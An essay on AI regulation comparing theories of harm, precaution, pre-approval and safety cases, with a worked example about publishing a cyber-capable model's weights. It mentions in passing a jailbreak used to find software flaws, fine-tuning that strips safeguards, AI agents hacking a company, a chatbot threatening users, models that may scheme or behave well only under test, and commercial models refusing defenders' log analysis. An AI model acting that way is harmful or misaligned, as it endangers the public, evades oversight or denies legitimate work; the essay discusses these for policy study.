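A month after the essay on extraordinary interventions appeared, the US government carried out one that arguably had all three features. On 12 June 2026, it used an emergency export-control order to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure compliance. The government cited national security but gave little documentation at first, according to *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026).

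The concern was a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which let people use Anthropic's Claude models to search software for security flaws. Anthropic replied that the problem was minor and that competing models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had it too. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that the government lifted the restrictions within three weeks.

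Anthropic's argument was about marginal risk, and the government may have had a good answer. Perhaps the new models found far more serious flaws than GPT-5.5 could. If a theory of harm had been required, the government would have had to say so, and to explain who was likely to exploit those flaws and why excluding foreigners would prevent it. Anthropic could then have disputed particular steps in the government's reasoning.

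Merger authorities sometimes change their minds when companies can respond to their theories of harm. The CMA could drop its theory about Call of Duty because the theory depended on a specific claim about Microsoft's profits, which better data contradicted. An AI regulator would have good reasons to keep some details secret, since publishing a jailbreak helps attackers use it. Merger authorities partly solve a similar problem by often letting a company's outside lawyers see a rival's confidential figures on condition that they don't pass them on.

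A stated theory also gives a court something to review. In *Tetra Laval*, the judges could separately examine whether drinks companies would switch to plastic and whether Tetra could put pressure on them. A judge who is told only that a model threatens national security can do little except accept or reject the government's word. But Tetra Laval waited about a year for its first judgment, even under a fast-track procedure, and a frontier model may be out of date by then. Review would help an AI developer much more if a court could suspend a weakly supported order within days or weeks.

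Knowing how a harm would happen also makes it easier to choose a remedy. The Commission approved the merger of Dow and DuPont once DuPont agreed to sell the research operation that the Commission was concerned about. If a regulator's theory is that a model supplies laboratory advice that amateur biologists lack, the developer could block that advice or reserve it for vetted researchers, and everyone else could keep using the model. In June, by contrast, an order aimed at foreign nationals also left Americans without the models. A theory about the model's own intentions helps less, because the developer may not know which part of the system to fix.

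Proponents also claim that requiring a theory of harm lets people find out when an official prediction was wrong. The German authority had said what it feared from Meta's purchase of Kustomer, so when Meta gave the company up a year later, anyone could compare those fears with what had happened. If the authority had blocked the deal, though, nobody would have learned what Meta would have done with Kustomer. Similarly, if regulators banned an AI model, people couldn't find out that the predicted harm was mistaken unless another company released a similar model without serious harm.

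Sometimes a ban ends and people can compare the prediction with the result. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and wanted a way to read any encrypted message, arguing that criminals could otherwise hide from the police. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The officials were probably right that some criminals would use encryption, but their theory left out how much everyone else would gain from it.

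### Who benefits from vague fear

Several critics think the biggest AI companies profit from talk of catastrophe. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) describes a story in which godlike AI is inevitable and only the people building it can keep humanity safe. Barrett advises readers to treat executives' apocalyptic warnings as misdirection, and observes that Altman and Amodei talk like passive witnesses to a danger someone else should prevent.

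These critics have different kinds of profit in mind. Dickinson worries that frightened lawmakers will pass complicated rules that large companies help to write and small ones struggle to follow. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that the companies escaped stricter rules by using distant dangers to draw attention away from discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but that none of them observed it.

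A theory-of-harm requirement would help prevent companies from getting a competitor's model banned, or presenting themselves as the only safe developer, just by describing a frightening future. Merger authorities have had some success in testing self-interested complaints. Sony campaigned hard against Microsoft's purchase of Activision, but its claims were specific enough for the CMA to check, and the CMA rejected the theory that Microsoft would withhold Activision's games from PlayStation.

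The requirement would still leave large companies with an advantage. They can afford to commission studies and hire experts to challenge a regulator's theory, as merging companies routinely do. A start-up whose model came under suspicion would have the same right to reply but much less money to spend on its reply. If the regulator had to prove its case, the richest developers would probably be the hardest to restrict, and they also tend to have the most capable models.

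### The tobacco objection

Industries have often used demands for proof to put off regulation. In December 1953, as Kayser-Bril recounts, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the scientific findings against their product. They decided to call for more research rather than attack the findings directly. Congress did not require even a warning on cigarette packets until 1965. Opponents of evidence-first AI policy fear a similar delay, and after a catastrophe it might be too late to correct the mistake.

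Defenders of the requirement can reply that the tobacco companies benefited from having no fixed standard of proof, because they could always ask for more evidence. By 1953, British and American researchers had found that smoking was far more common among lung-cancer patients than among other people. An authority that only had to show that cigarettes more likely than not caused cancer could probably have won its case in the 1950s. A theory-of-harm requirement specifies what the regulator has to prove and to what standard. Once the regulator has met that standard, the company can't delay the decision by calling for another study.

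Kayser-Bril says AI companies have mostly done the opposite of the tobacco companies by emphasising possible future dangers. But they have had little reason to demand proof of catastrophic risk while no one needed it to regulate them. Meta and YouTube used the tobacco companies' tactic in court this year, when their experts said the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. If a law required proof of catastrophic risk before a model could be restricted, AI developers might start to dispute the evidence in the same way.

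The reply also depends on whether the regulator can get the evidence. Researchers could prove the case against cigarettes because many smokers had already died. An AI regulator would need test results and internal documents instead, and developers control most of these. The transparency and reporting duties that Narayanan and Kapoor favour would help, and so would some of the merger authorities' powers, such as fining companies for misleading answers and pausing the review deadline when documents are late. Without such powers, a developer could defeat a theory of harm by not running the tests most likely to support it.

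## The case for precaution or proof of safety instead

If a developer can defeat a theory of harm by not running the tests, a government can remove that advantage in two ways. It can act on weaker evidence, which is what people usually mean by precaution, or it can make the developer produce the evidence by keeping a model off the market until the developer proves it safe.

### When nobody knows the odds

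In *Synthetic futures and competition law* (2025), Ioannis Lianos argues that competition authorities already apply the precautionary principle to AI and are right to do so.

His argument depends on how much an authority knows. Under *risk*, it knows the possible outcomes and how likely each one is, as an insurer does with car theft. Under *uncertainty*, it knows what might happen but can't soundly estimate the probabilities. Under *ignorance*, it doesn't know what might happen, as with harms nobody has thought of. How often a chatbot tells patients to take the wrong dose is a risk, because researchers can measure it. Whether a model will lead someone to build a biological weapon is closer to uncertainty.

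Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies the cost of each outcome by its probability. This works well for risks like car theft, but under uncertainty officials have to guess the probability, and under ignorance they leave the harm out. The merger standard has a similar weakness, because an authority can hardly show that a harm is more likely than not if nobody can estimate its probability.

Lianos adds that the usual methods focus on typical outcomes and so underestimate rare but enormous losses, known as *fat tails*. Suppose floods cost a town €1 million in most years but €1 billion about once a century. The average is roughly €11 million a year. But a council that checked the last 20 years of records would have about a four-in-five chance of finding no €1 billion year, and would then budget for €1 million.

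Lianos distinguishes harms that people can reverse at modest cost from harms they can't realistically reverse. A company can usually switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back copies that others have downloaded.

Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty is normally no excuse for ignoring a serious threat. Under the strong version, a regulator must act as soon as the evidence of a threat passes a low minimum.

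Precaution changes what counts as enough evidence. A regulator can give more weight to signs of serious, irreversible harm than to signs that an activity is harmless. It can accept more false positives to avoid false negatives, or presume danger until someone produces better information. Suppose one laboratory finds that a model can guide a novice through making a virus, and an equally good laboratory finds that it can't. A regulator that had to show danger was more likely than not might lose its case, because the evidence is balanced. A precautionary regulator could restrict the model while it waited for a third study.

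Lianos would match the response to how much is known about the risk. If nobody has evidence about what harm might follow, and containing it would be impossible or very costly, he thinks even a ban may be justified. If the possible harms are known but their likelihood isn't, he would put the burden of proof on companies in the most dangerous categories and adjust the rules as the regulator learned more. If there is good evidence about both the harms and their likelihood, he would go back to judging each case separately.

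His best example of precaution in practice is pricing software. In one set of experiments, programs consistently learned by trial and error to charge more than competitive prices, without being instructed to and without communicating. Other economists found many such results fragile, and there was little evidence from real markets. Members of Congress still introduced bills in 2024 to restrict such software.

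Lawmakers acted before economists agreed, but that doesn't show that authorities can win cases this way. EU courts still reject "purely hypothetical" effects on competition. Lianos also limits his argument to competition and says only that existential threats may call for precaution too. The extension seems natural, because a catastrophe would be irreversible and its losses would have a very fat tail. But nobody can safely stage a catastrophe as an experiment, the way economists could run their pricing experiments on a computer.

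### How long to wait

Requiring strong evidence of harm before regulating can also lead companies to produce or share less of it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recalls that Microsoft launched a chatbot in February 2023 that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, so outside researchers learned little from it. Lawyers also often advise engineers not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court.

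A good record may also provide very little evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth in 1986, and engineers neglected warnings about that flight partly because of the earlier successes.

Casper and colleagues argue that some of today's calls for more research resemble the tobacco industry's tactics. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who helped run its campaign of delay and later regretted it. Green wrote, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

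Casper and colleagues ask for less than that quotation suggests. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. They argue that limited knowledge can justify postponing a ban, but is a reason to quickly introduce duties such as registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents, because a mistake there would have minor consequences. They list 15 measures of this kind, several of which California and New York have since adopted.

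One of the 15 proposals would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, so a company that had tested much less than the others would look careless. Critics worry that information gathered this way will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that if it does, the evidence will have persuaded lawmakers, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want.

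This argument is compatible with requiring a theory of harm before a regulator stops a model, as long as the regulator doesn't need one to ask questions.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, is more sceptical of AI regulation but accepts that regulators can't always wait. AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024) argues that nobody can manage a harm without a theory of how it arises. It adds that developers of general-purpose models can't list every harm in advance, because people use the models in so many ways and even the developers don't know why the models produce particular outputs. In such cases, it recommends comparing the worst that could follow from releasing a technology with the worst that could follow from holding it back, including the benefits people would miss. When the probability of catastrophe is unknown, it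 recommends intervening once "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent.

Whether a regulator should wait before acting probably depends on whether it will learn anything in time, and whether anyone can undo a mistake made in the meantime. Waiting makes sense if a company is offering a model to a few thousand testers and can withdraw it, but much less sense if the company is about to publish the model for anyone to download.

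### Testing before approval

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first test it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the results to decide whether to allow the sale. The FDA can keep the drug off the market without proving that it is dangerous. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this combination of compulsory testing and a veto *approval regulation* and examine whether it would suit frontier AI.

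The testing and the veto reinforce each other. Drug companies follow the FDA's instructions on how to run trials because they can't sell their drugs otherwise. They also test more than they would if they only had to convince their own managers. And they have a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, because they will need its approval for their next product. An AI developer that releases several models a year would have even more reason to stay on good terms with its regulator.

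A regulator's veto matters most before a product goes on sale. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies.

Carpenter and Ezell find that much of what makes regulatory approval work for drugs is missing in AI. A drug is a particular molecule, but customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to tools that make it more capable, so the regulator would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Doctors have also studied liver damage for decades, and a trial with thousands of patients can show how often a drug causes it. Catastrophic AI risk has no such well-established indicators. Testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined, as financial regulators did before 2008, when their stress tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

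A failed drug can be withheld without harming anyone, but someone might steal an unreleased AI model. That suggests requiring approval before training, a much bigger intervention than requiring it before release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes moving toward this in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later explain why each run was acceptably safe, and eventually perhaps need permission, as companies do for rocket launches.

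A developer might also train a model secretly or move abroad. Carpenter and Ezell think the companies that supply computing power could detect the largest training runs, but any national system would be limited without international cooperation.

Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that requiring approval for frontier AI is impossible. In 1906 the American government could only remove bad drugs already on sale. It started reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, and in 1962 it began requiring manufacturers to prove that their drugs work. Lighter AI rules could similarly teach regulators what to test for. But, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, the worst harm might happen while regulators are still learning.

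American courts might not be much of an obstacle to AI licensing. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a licensing system would be constitutional even if the First Amendment protects language models, because the licensing procedures would give developers enough legal safeguards.

### Who has the evidence

Whoever bears the burden of proof has a reason to gather evidence. With frontier AI, often only the developer can do so, because it has the model, the test results, the staff who trained the model and the money for more tests.

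Suppose a developer suspects that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. A proper trial with volunteers would take three months and cost €5 million. If the regulator has to prove danger, the developer has a good reason to skip the trial, because it can release the model without one and a bad result could block the release. If the developer has to prove safety instead, it can't release the model without running the trial.

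Merger authorities can demand documents, but that power would be of little use to an AI regulator if the developer never ran the relevant test. Merger authorities can also learn a lot from customers and competitors who know the market, while perhaps nobody outside an AI company knows what its unreleased model can do. Carpenter and Ezell describe regulators who see only some of a developer's tests, or who assess the original model but never see a modified version. They contrast this with banking, where American government agencies employed over 60,000 examiners in 2022. An AI regulator with so little information could lose case after case even if the danger was real.

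Shifting the burden of proof to the developer creates a different problem, because the developer will want to run the safety tests in the way most likely to make its model look safe. The regulator therefore has to set the test method or have someone else do the testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

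Other American proposals this autumn differed on who should have to act first. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including evaluations before a model's release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and the government the power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic's October draft left the burden with the government and would have had a judge in Washington decide whether to halt a model (The News International, 2026, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*).

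### How a safety case works

A developer that has to prove safety would normally use a safety case. The British nuclear industry formally introduced these in 1965, and several industries now need a regulator to accept one before they can build or run a plant. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how one might work for an AI model. The reader of a safety case assumes that the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

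The developer first makes a claim and states its scope. It might claim that a model, offered only through the company's own service and with its safeguards on, has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument then divides this into smaller claims that would together make it true, each with its own evidence:

1. The company has identified the abilities a model would need to cause such an event. The evidence might be a report by outside experts on weapons and cyberattacks.
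2. The model lacks those abilities. The evidence would be test results, including attempts by outsiders to get dangerous help from it.
3. The model won't gain those abilities when users connect it to better tools. The evidence might be a forecast based on how much earlier models improved.

If the third claim holds for only a year, the developer has to make a new case after that.

A safety case is close to a theory of harm in reverse. A company can defeat a theory of harm by undermining one step in it, as Meta did over its acquisition of Within. A developer making a safety case has to rule out every route to disaster, so a critic can defeat it by finding one that is still open. If there are ten independent routes and the developer is 99% sure that each is closed, it can be only about 90% sure that all of them are.

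### What developers can't yet show

Buhl and colleagues describe four ways a developer can argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe: the model is incapable of it, safeguards would stop it, the model reliably won't do it, or other AI systems have verified that it won't. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues thought only the first argument had reasonably established methods. Researchers knew much less about how to support the other three, partly because a model might behave well only during tests.

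The argument that a model is safe because it is incapable of causing harm stops working as models improve. This may already have happened in cybersecurity. After OpenAI's agents hacked into another company in July, a developer of similar agents could hardly argue that they were incapable of such an attack, so it would have to show that its controls work.

Tests alone can't show that the probability of a disaster is as low as one in ten million. To be 95% sure that a model fails less often than that, a developer would need about 30 million realistic trials without a failure. The rest of the safety case has to come from understanding why the disaster wouldn't happen, and developers don't yet understand their models well enough for that.

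Buhl and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases make industries safer, though most practitioners think they do. Experts disagree about what an adequate safety case for AI would contain, and regulators need enough skilled people to review safety cases. Buhl and colleagues advise decision-makers not to rely on AI safety cases until the methods are more robust.

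Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) give more reasons for caution in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Writing from the field of safety engineering, they complain that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Engineers build a safety case from the start of a project and change the design as they find hazards. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in testing. In AI, safety cases have mostly been written once the model is finished, to argue that nobody has found a serious problem with it.

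Reviewing a safety case properly takes a lot of work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how a team led by Stephen Barrett examined Google DeepMind's argument about *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. Team members first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then checked its logic, searched for counterclaims and weighed the evidence on whether the model could act stealthily. A regulator would have to repeat this work for each of the many other dangers.

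A polished document may also no longer show that its writers understand the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that developers are working under time pressure and increasingly using AI to write such documents. They want anyone who approves a system to show that they can explain the safety case, challenge its weak points, and predict what would happen if conditions changed. They have designed tests of these abilities but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

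They also observe that developers don't give customers safety cases for the models they sell. A company that wants an AI agent to write the software for its factory robots therefore has to make its own safety case without knowing much about the most important component, the model.

### Standards set in advance

Individual developers would have less to prove if standards already defined what a safe model requires. Hovenkamp argues for such standards in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), published in his newsletter, The Monopoly Problem. He disagrees with Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who thinks existing law, the courts and the FTC can deal with dangerous AI products. They would mostly act after the harm had occurred. If that worked well enough, he argues, it would be hard to explain why so many organisations set standards in advance for buildings, electrical goods and medical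 devices.

Hovenkamp thinks legislation is too political and too slow a way to set the standards. He also doesn't trust AI companies to agree among themselves on how fast to innovate, because they would choose the most profitable pace. He prefers standard-setting organisations, of which the United States has about 600, some with government members. The National Fire Protection Association, for example, helps local governments write building codes. Such bodies usually can't enforce their standards by law, but their members can agree not to use unsafe products, and insurers can refuse to cover those products.

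Antitrust law gives standard-setting organisations a lot of discretion. In *Eliason*, a court upheld an organisation's standards for commercial refrigerators. A manufacturer whose design had failed them would have had to show discrimination, or that the conduct as a whole was clearly anticompetitive and unreasonable. The same rule for AI would put the burden of proof on a developer whose model had failed the standard, and the organisation wouldn't need a new theory of harm for each model.

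Established companies may write the standards to suit themselves. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel electrical conduit arranged votes against plastic conduit regardless of its merits. A few large AI companies could use standards in much the same way against models that anyone can download.

Electrical standards also draw on long experience of what starts fires. Buhl and colleagues doubt that experts know exactly which precautions would make a frontier model safe, so they prefer safety cases for now, with fixed rules where the risk is better understood. Protection against theft looks like a good place to start with fixed rules, because many other industries already have to keep valuable secrets.

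### Whether precaution forbids everything

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong precaution leads to paralysis. Holding back a model that finds software flaws keeps it from criminals, but also from the people who repair the software. A delay might also let a less careful company get ahead, or lead to deaths if the model would have helped develop a medicine. If any serious but speculative danger is enough to forbid an action, strong precaution forbids both the release and the delay.

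Lianos replies that regulators can count the lost benefits as possible harms of regulation and compare the dangers of regulating with those of not regulating. He also draws on the philosopher Daniel Steel, who holds that a precaution should be in proportion to how plausible and severe the threat is. Carpenter and Ezell similarly warn that being able to imagine the end of the world doesn't justify the strictest possible rule.

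This answers Sunstein, but it makes precaution more demanding, because a regulator has to explain how each of two dangers would come about to judge which is more plausible. That requirement is hard to reconcile with Lianos's own suggestion that a complete lack of evidence could sometimes justify a ban, since almost any new technology might then qualify for one.

The reply also works better for short delays than for permanent bans, because a government can end a three-month delay if the fears prove wrong but can't reverse a pandemic. Temporary restrictions may become permanent, as Easterbrook feared, so it would help if they expired unless the regulator gave new reasons to keep them. That fits Lianos's view that precautionary measures should develop step by step as the regulator learns.

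### Whether anyone can prove a model safe

Buhl and colleagues accept that nobody can assess every way people might use a general-purpose model. A government that demanded proof of safety might therefore ban all such models without admitting it.

A safety case only has to cover a stated use. A developer that couldn't justify releasing a model to the public might still be able to justify offering it to 500 vetted hospitals. Regulators in other industries often set one level of risk that is never acceptable and a lower one that always is. Between those levels, companies have to take every reasonable precaution. An AI regulator could do the same, and the result would depend heavily on where it set the two levels.

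Restricting use to the hospitals means everyone else goes without the model. The restriction also helps mainly with misuse, because a model that might escape its developer's control could be dangerous even while only the developer's own staff are using it.

Buhl and colleagues argue that developers of the most dangerous systems shouldn't deploy them if they can't make an adequate safety case. That is reasonable for systems that really are that dangerous, but it would be absurd for a program that recommends films. Lawmakers would still have to decide which models need a safety case, and they could hardly do that without some idea of how a model might cause a catastrophe.

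## The case for an adapted theory of harm, with a worked example

Lawmakers could make the regulator state how the harm would happen, and then divide the work of proving it between the regulator and the developer. This would be an alternative to making the regulator prove danger or making the developer prove safety.

### Who supports parts of this approach

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends policies that generate evidence, because people know too little about AI today. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy restrictions for now while preparing to regulate well later. Companies would report their test results, auditors would check them, and agencies would hire technical experts years before needing them. Winter and Bullock think AI could, within ten years, change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did,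 so they would fund such preparations even with a 95% chance of wasting the money. They also favor *if-then* rules, which take effect only when a specified event happens. People who disagree about whether AI will become dangerous can still agree on a rule for what to do if it does.

Herbosch's *Beyond the False Dichotomy* argues for building on existing law and, like Casper and colleagues, favours procedural duties such as keeping records and monitoring risks. One of Herbosch's examples is SB 813, a California bill that would let developers use a safety certificate as evidence of reasonable care. Herbosch mostly examines liability and discrimination law, where victims can sue after they are harmed, so the argument gives less support to a power to stop a release.

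The design below combines these ideas with methods from merger control. None of these writers has proposed it, and it includes a power to delay a release, which goes beyond the mostly procedural duties they favour.

### How the design would work

The developer would already have registered its model and assessed the risks, as Casper and colleagues suggest. The regulator would then proceed as follows:

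1. It can open an inquiry on modest grounds, such as one worrying test result, much as the CMA needs only a realistic prospect of harm in its first phase. The developer can't release the model during the inquiry, but the regulator has to meet a deadline.
2. It writes down its theory of harm, including what evidence would change its mind.
3. It can make the developer hand over its test results and pay for further tests by independent experts. If the developer refuses, the regulator can assume that the results would have been bad.
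4. If the model crosses a capability threshold that lawmakers or the regulator set in advance, the regulator can presume that the model would substantially help attackers. The developer can rebut this with better evidence.
5. It considers the developer's theory of benefit, which has to meet the same standard of proof as the theory of harm.
6. It chooses the mildest remedy that would deal with the harm. The options run from monitoring, through extra safeguards and access for vetted users only, to a delay. Every restriction expires unless the regulator justifies it again.

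As under the Clayton Act, the regulator would have to show that the release more likely than not created a substantial risk of disaster, but would not have to show that the disaster itself was likely. The threshold for a substantial risk would depend on how severe the harm would be and how long the restriction would last.

The threshold should depend on what a model can do. Winter and Bullock note that SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months, because the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. A more recent case is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. According to the company's own description, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, but further training made it score more than twice as high on tests of exploiting software flaws. A threshold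 based on the size of the base model would have treated the two alike.

The developer should be able to present its model's benefits from the start of the inquiry. Otherwise the regulator might spend the whole inquiry looking for dangers and consider the benefits only after making up its mind. The draft EU merger guidelines let companies present benefits before the Commission has found any harm, according to A&O Shearman's *EU merger control reimagined*.

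### The example release

The example release is invented. A developer plans to publish a new model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. Anyone could then download the model, change it and run it privately. In the developer's own tests, the model broke into most of the simulated company networks it attacked. The regulator fears that moderately skilled criminal groups could use it to disable hospital networks, so it opens an inquiry and writes this theory of harm:

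> Criminal groups with moderate technical skill already try to extort money from hospitals, but many of their attacks fail because they lack expertise. Soon after publication, someone would remove the model's safeguards and share the altered copy, which these groups could run on rented computers. The altered model would supply the missing expertise, so more attacks would succeed. Many hospitals could not protect themselves in time because they have old equipment and few security staff. Several hospitals in one region could lose their networks at once, and patients would die because of delayed treatment. If the developer held the weights back, these groups would probably have no comparable model for about six months, and hospitals could use that time to fix their most serious weaknesses.

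The developer can challenge each link separately:

| Link | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on hospitals often fail for lack of expertise | Police and insurance records of failed attacks | Records showing that most attacks fail for other reasons |
| The groups could get and run an unsafe copy | Testers remove the safeguards cheaply | The safeguards hold, or the model needs computers the groups can't get |
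| The copy would make more attacks succeed | Volunteers do much better with it than with models already public | Volunteers do about equally well with both |
| Hospitals couldn't protect themselves in time | Past repairs took many months | Most hospitals could install the repairs within weeks |
| Patients would die | Death rates during earlier network failures | Hospitals coped safely on paper or sent patients elsewhere |
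| A delay would keep a comparable model from the groups | Public models trail the new one by several months | An equally capable model is already public |

The second link is probably easy to prove for the safeguards and harder for the computers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. They would therefore assess the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from the weights, instead of the model as released. Less skilled groups could download someone else's altered copy. Z.ai helped write this framework and has a commercial interest in open releases, which makes its warnings about them more persuasive. Running the largest models, however, takes a lot of computing power. The developer of Kimi K3, another Chinese model that anyone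 can download, recommends using at least 64 specialised chips.

For the third link, the regulator could start with existing tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests by the British government's AI Security Institute in which models attack simulated networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The networks have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-protected hospital.

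The regulator could therefore order a trial on a copy of a typical hospital network. Suppose 20 teams of moderately skilled volunteers use the new model and 20 similar teams use the best model already public. If 12 teams succeed with the new model and four with the old one, the regulator has good evidence for this link. If 11 teams succeed with the old model instead of four, the theory fails, even though the new model can plainly help with an attack.

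The presumption applies until someone has run this trial. If the model's test results are above the threshold, the regulator can treat the third link as proved unless the developer uses the trial to show otherwise. The regulator still has to prove the other five links.

The last link is the counterfactual. AISI found that two leading public models performed about as well at cyberattacks as private models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, similarly judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities close to those of a private model released four months before it. If the example model is about as good as today's best private models, criminals might otherwise have to wait roughly half a year for a comparable public model. But AISI warns that its results don't predict whether public models will match the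 big jump private models made in April 2026.

### The developer's theory of benefit

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The developer in the example could argue that its model would help people repair hospitals' software in the same way.

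It could also argue that defenders need a copy they control. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how staff at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents hacked into in July, tried to use commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the records inside the company. A hospital under attack could have the same problem, and it may also have patient data that it doesn't want to send to an outside company.

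The developer would also have to support each link in the theory of benefit. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix, tests it and gets hospitals to install it. A small hospital may have neither the computers nor the staff to run the model.

The developer would also have to explain why hospitals couldn't get these benefits without full publication. Commey suggests that vetted organisations could keep a private copy of the weights for emergencies. That would have solved Hugging Face's problem, so it weakens the case for publishing the weights immediately. But hospitals also depend on software maintained by volunteers, and a list of vetted users would probably miss many of those volunteers.

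### Choosing the narrowest remedy

If the developer offered the model only through its own service, monitoring might be enough, because the developer could block suspicious customers. It can't do that once other people have copies of the model, and extra safeguards wouldn't help much if users can remove them. The regulator might therefore delay publication of the weights for six months. Meanwhile, the public could use the monitored service, and hospital security teams and their suppliers would get fuller access. A permanent ban would be hard to justify because, under the regulator's own theory, the criminals will probably have a comparable model after about six months.

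Z.ai chose a milder version of this remedy for GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai first gave access to selected security partners. It released the weights after the partners had spent two weeks evaluating the model's safety, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

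Whether a delay protects anyone depends on who is faster. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a typical defender puts protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^−(μ + λ)τ)

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the delay in years. Commey's illustrative rates are 2.5 and 0.95 a year, so defenders need about five months on average and attackers just over a year. A six-month delay gives defenders about a 60% chance of being ready in time, and a two-week delay about 9%. If attackers needed only three months on average, a six-month delay would give defenders a 37% chance, and an unlimited delay only 38%. In that case, helping hospitals install repairs faster would do more good than extending the delay.

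These rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured how quickly attackers find substitutes or how quickly defenders protect themselves. The formula also leaves out the risk that a vetted user leaks the model. But it shows what the regulator needs to find out before setting the length of a delay.

Commey also warns that a restriction can backfire. Well-funded attackers may steal a model or buy access through intermediaries while a small hospital waits for permission. If attackers usually get a substitute before defenders do, withholding the model gives them an advantage. The regulator's theory concerns moderately skilled groups, which have fewer such options, so a delay makes more sense against them than against a foreign intelligence agency.

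### Objections from both sides

People who distrust official predictions would say that the presumption again allows restrictions without proof. Judges have long experience linking market shares to harm, but nobody has a comparable record linking test scores to attacks on hospitals. As models improve, every new one may cross a fixed threshold, and the regulator would then start each case with the hardest link already presumed. Even a six-month delay could use up most of the time in which a developer's model is worth choosing, if public models catch up with private ones in four to seven months.

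Winter and Bullock discuss a similar objection to their own plan, that regulators who are given a power may start to imagine problems that call for it. They answer that elected politicians can supervise the regulators, and that powers to gather information aren't easily abused. The second point doesn't cover a power to delay releases.

A better safeguard is to keep checking the presumption against trial results. If ten models crossed the threshold and only three helped volunteers in later trials, the threshold would be too low and the regulator should have to raise it. The regulator should also pay for the trial when a small developer can't afford one. With these safeguards the presumption seems defensible, but it would still delay some harmless models.

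People who worry more about catastrophe would object to making the regulator name a mechanism, since the regulator may then miss harms that nobody foresaw. Z.ai writes that GLM-5.3's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". If a regulator had needed a full theory of harm before it could ask for tests, it might never have examined that ability. The design avoids this problem by requiring the theory only after the inquiry has begun.

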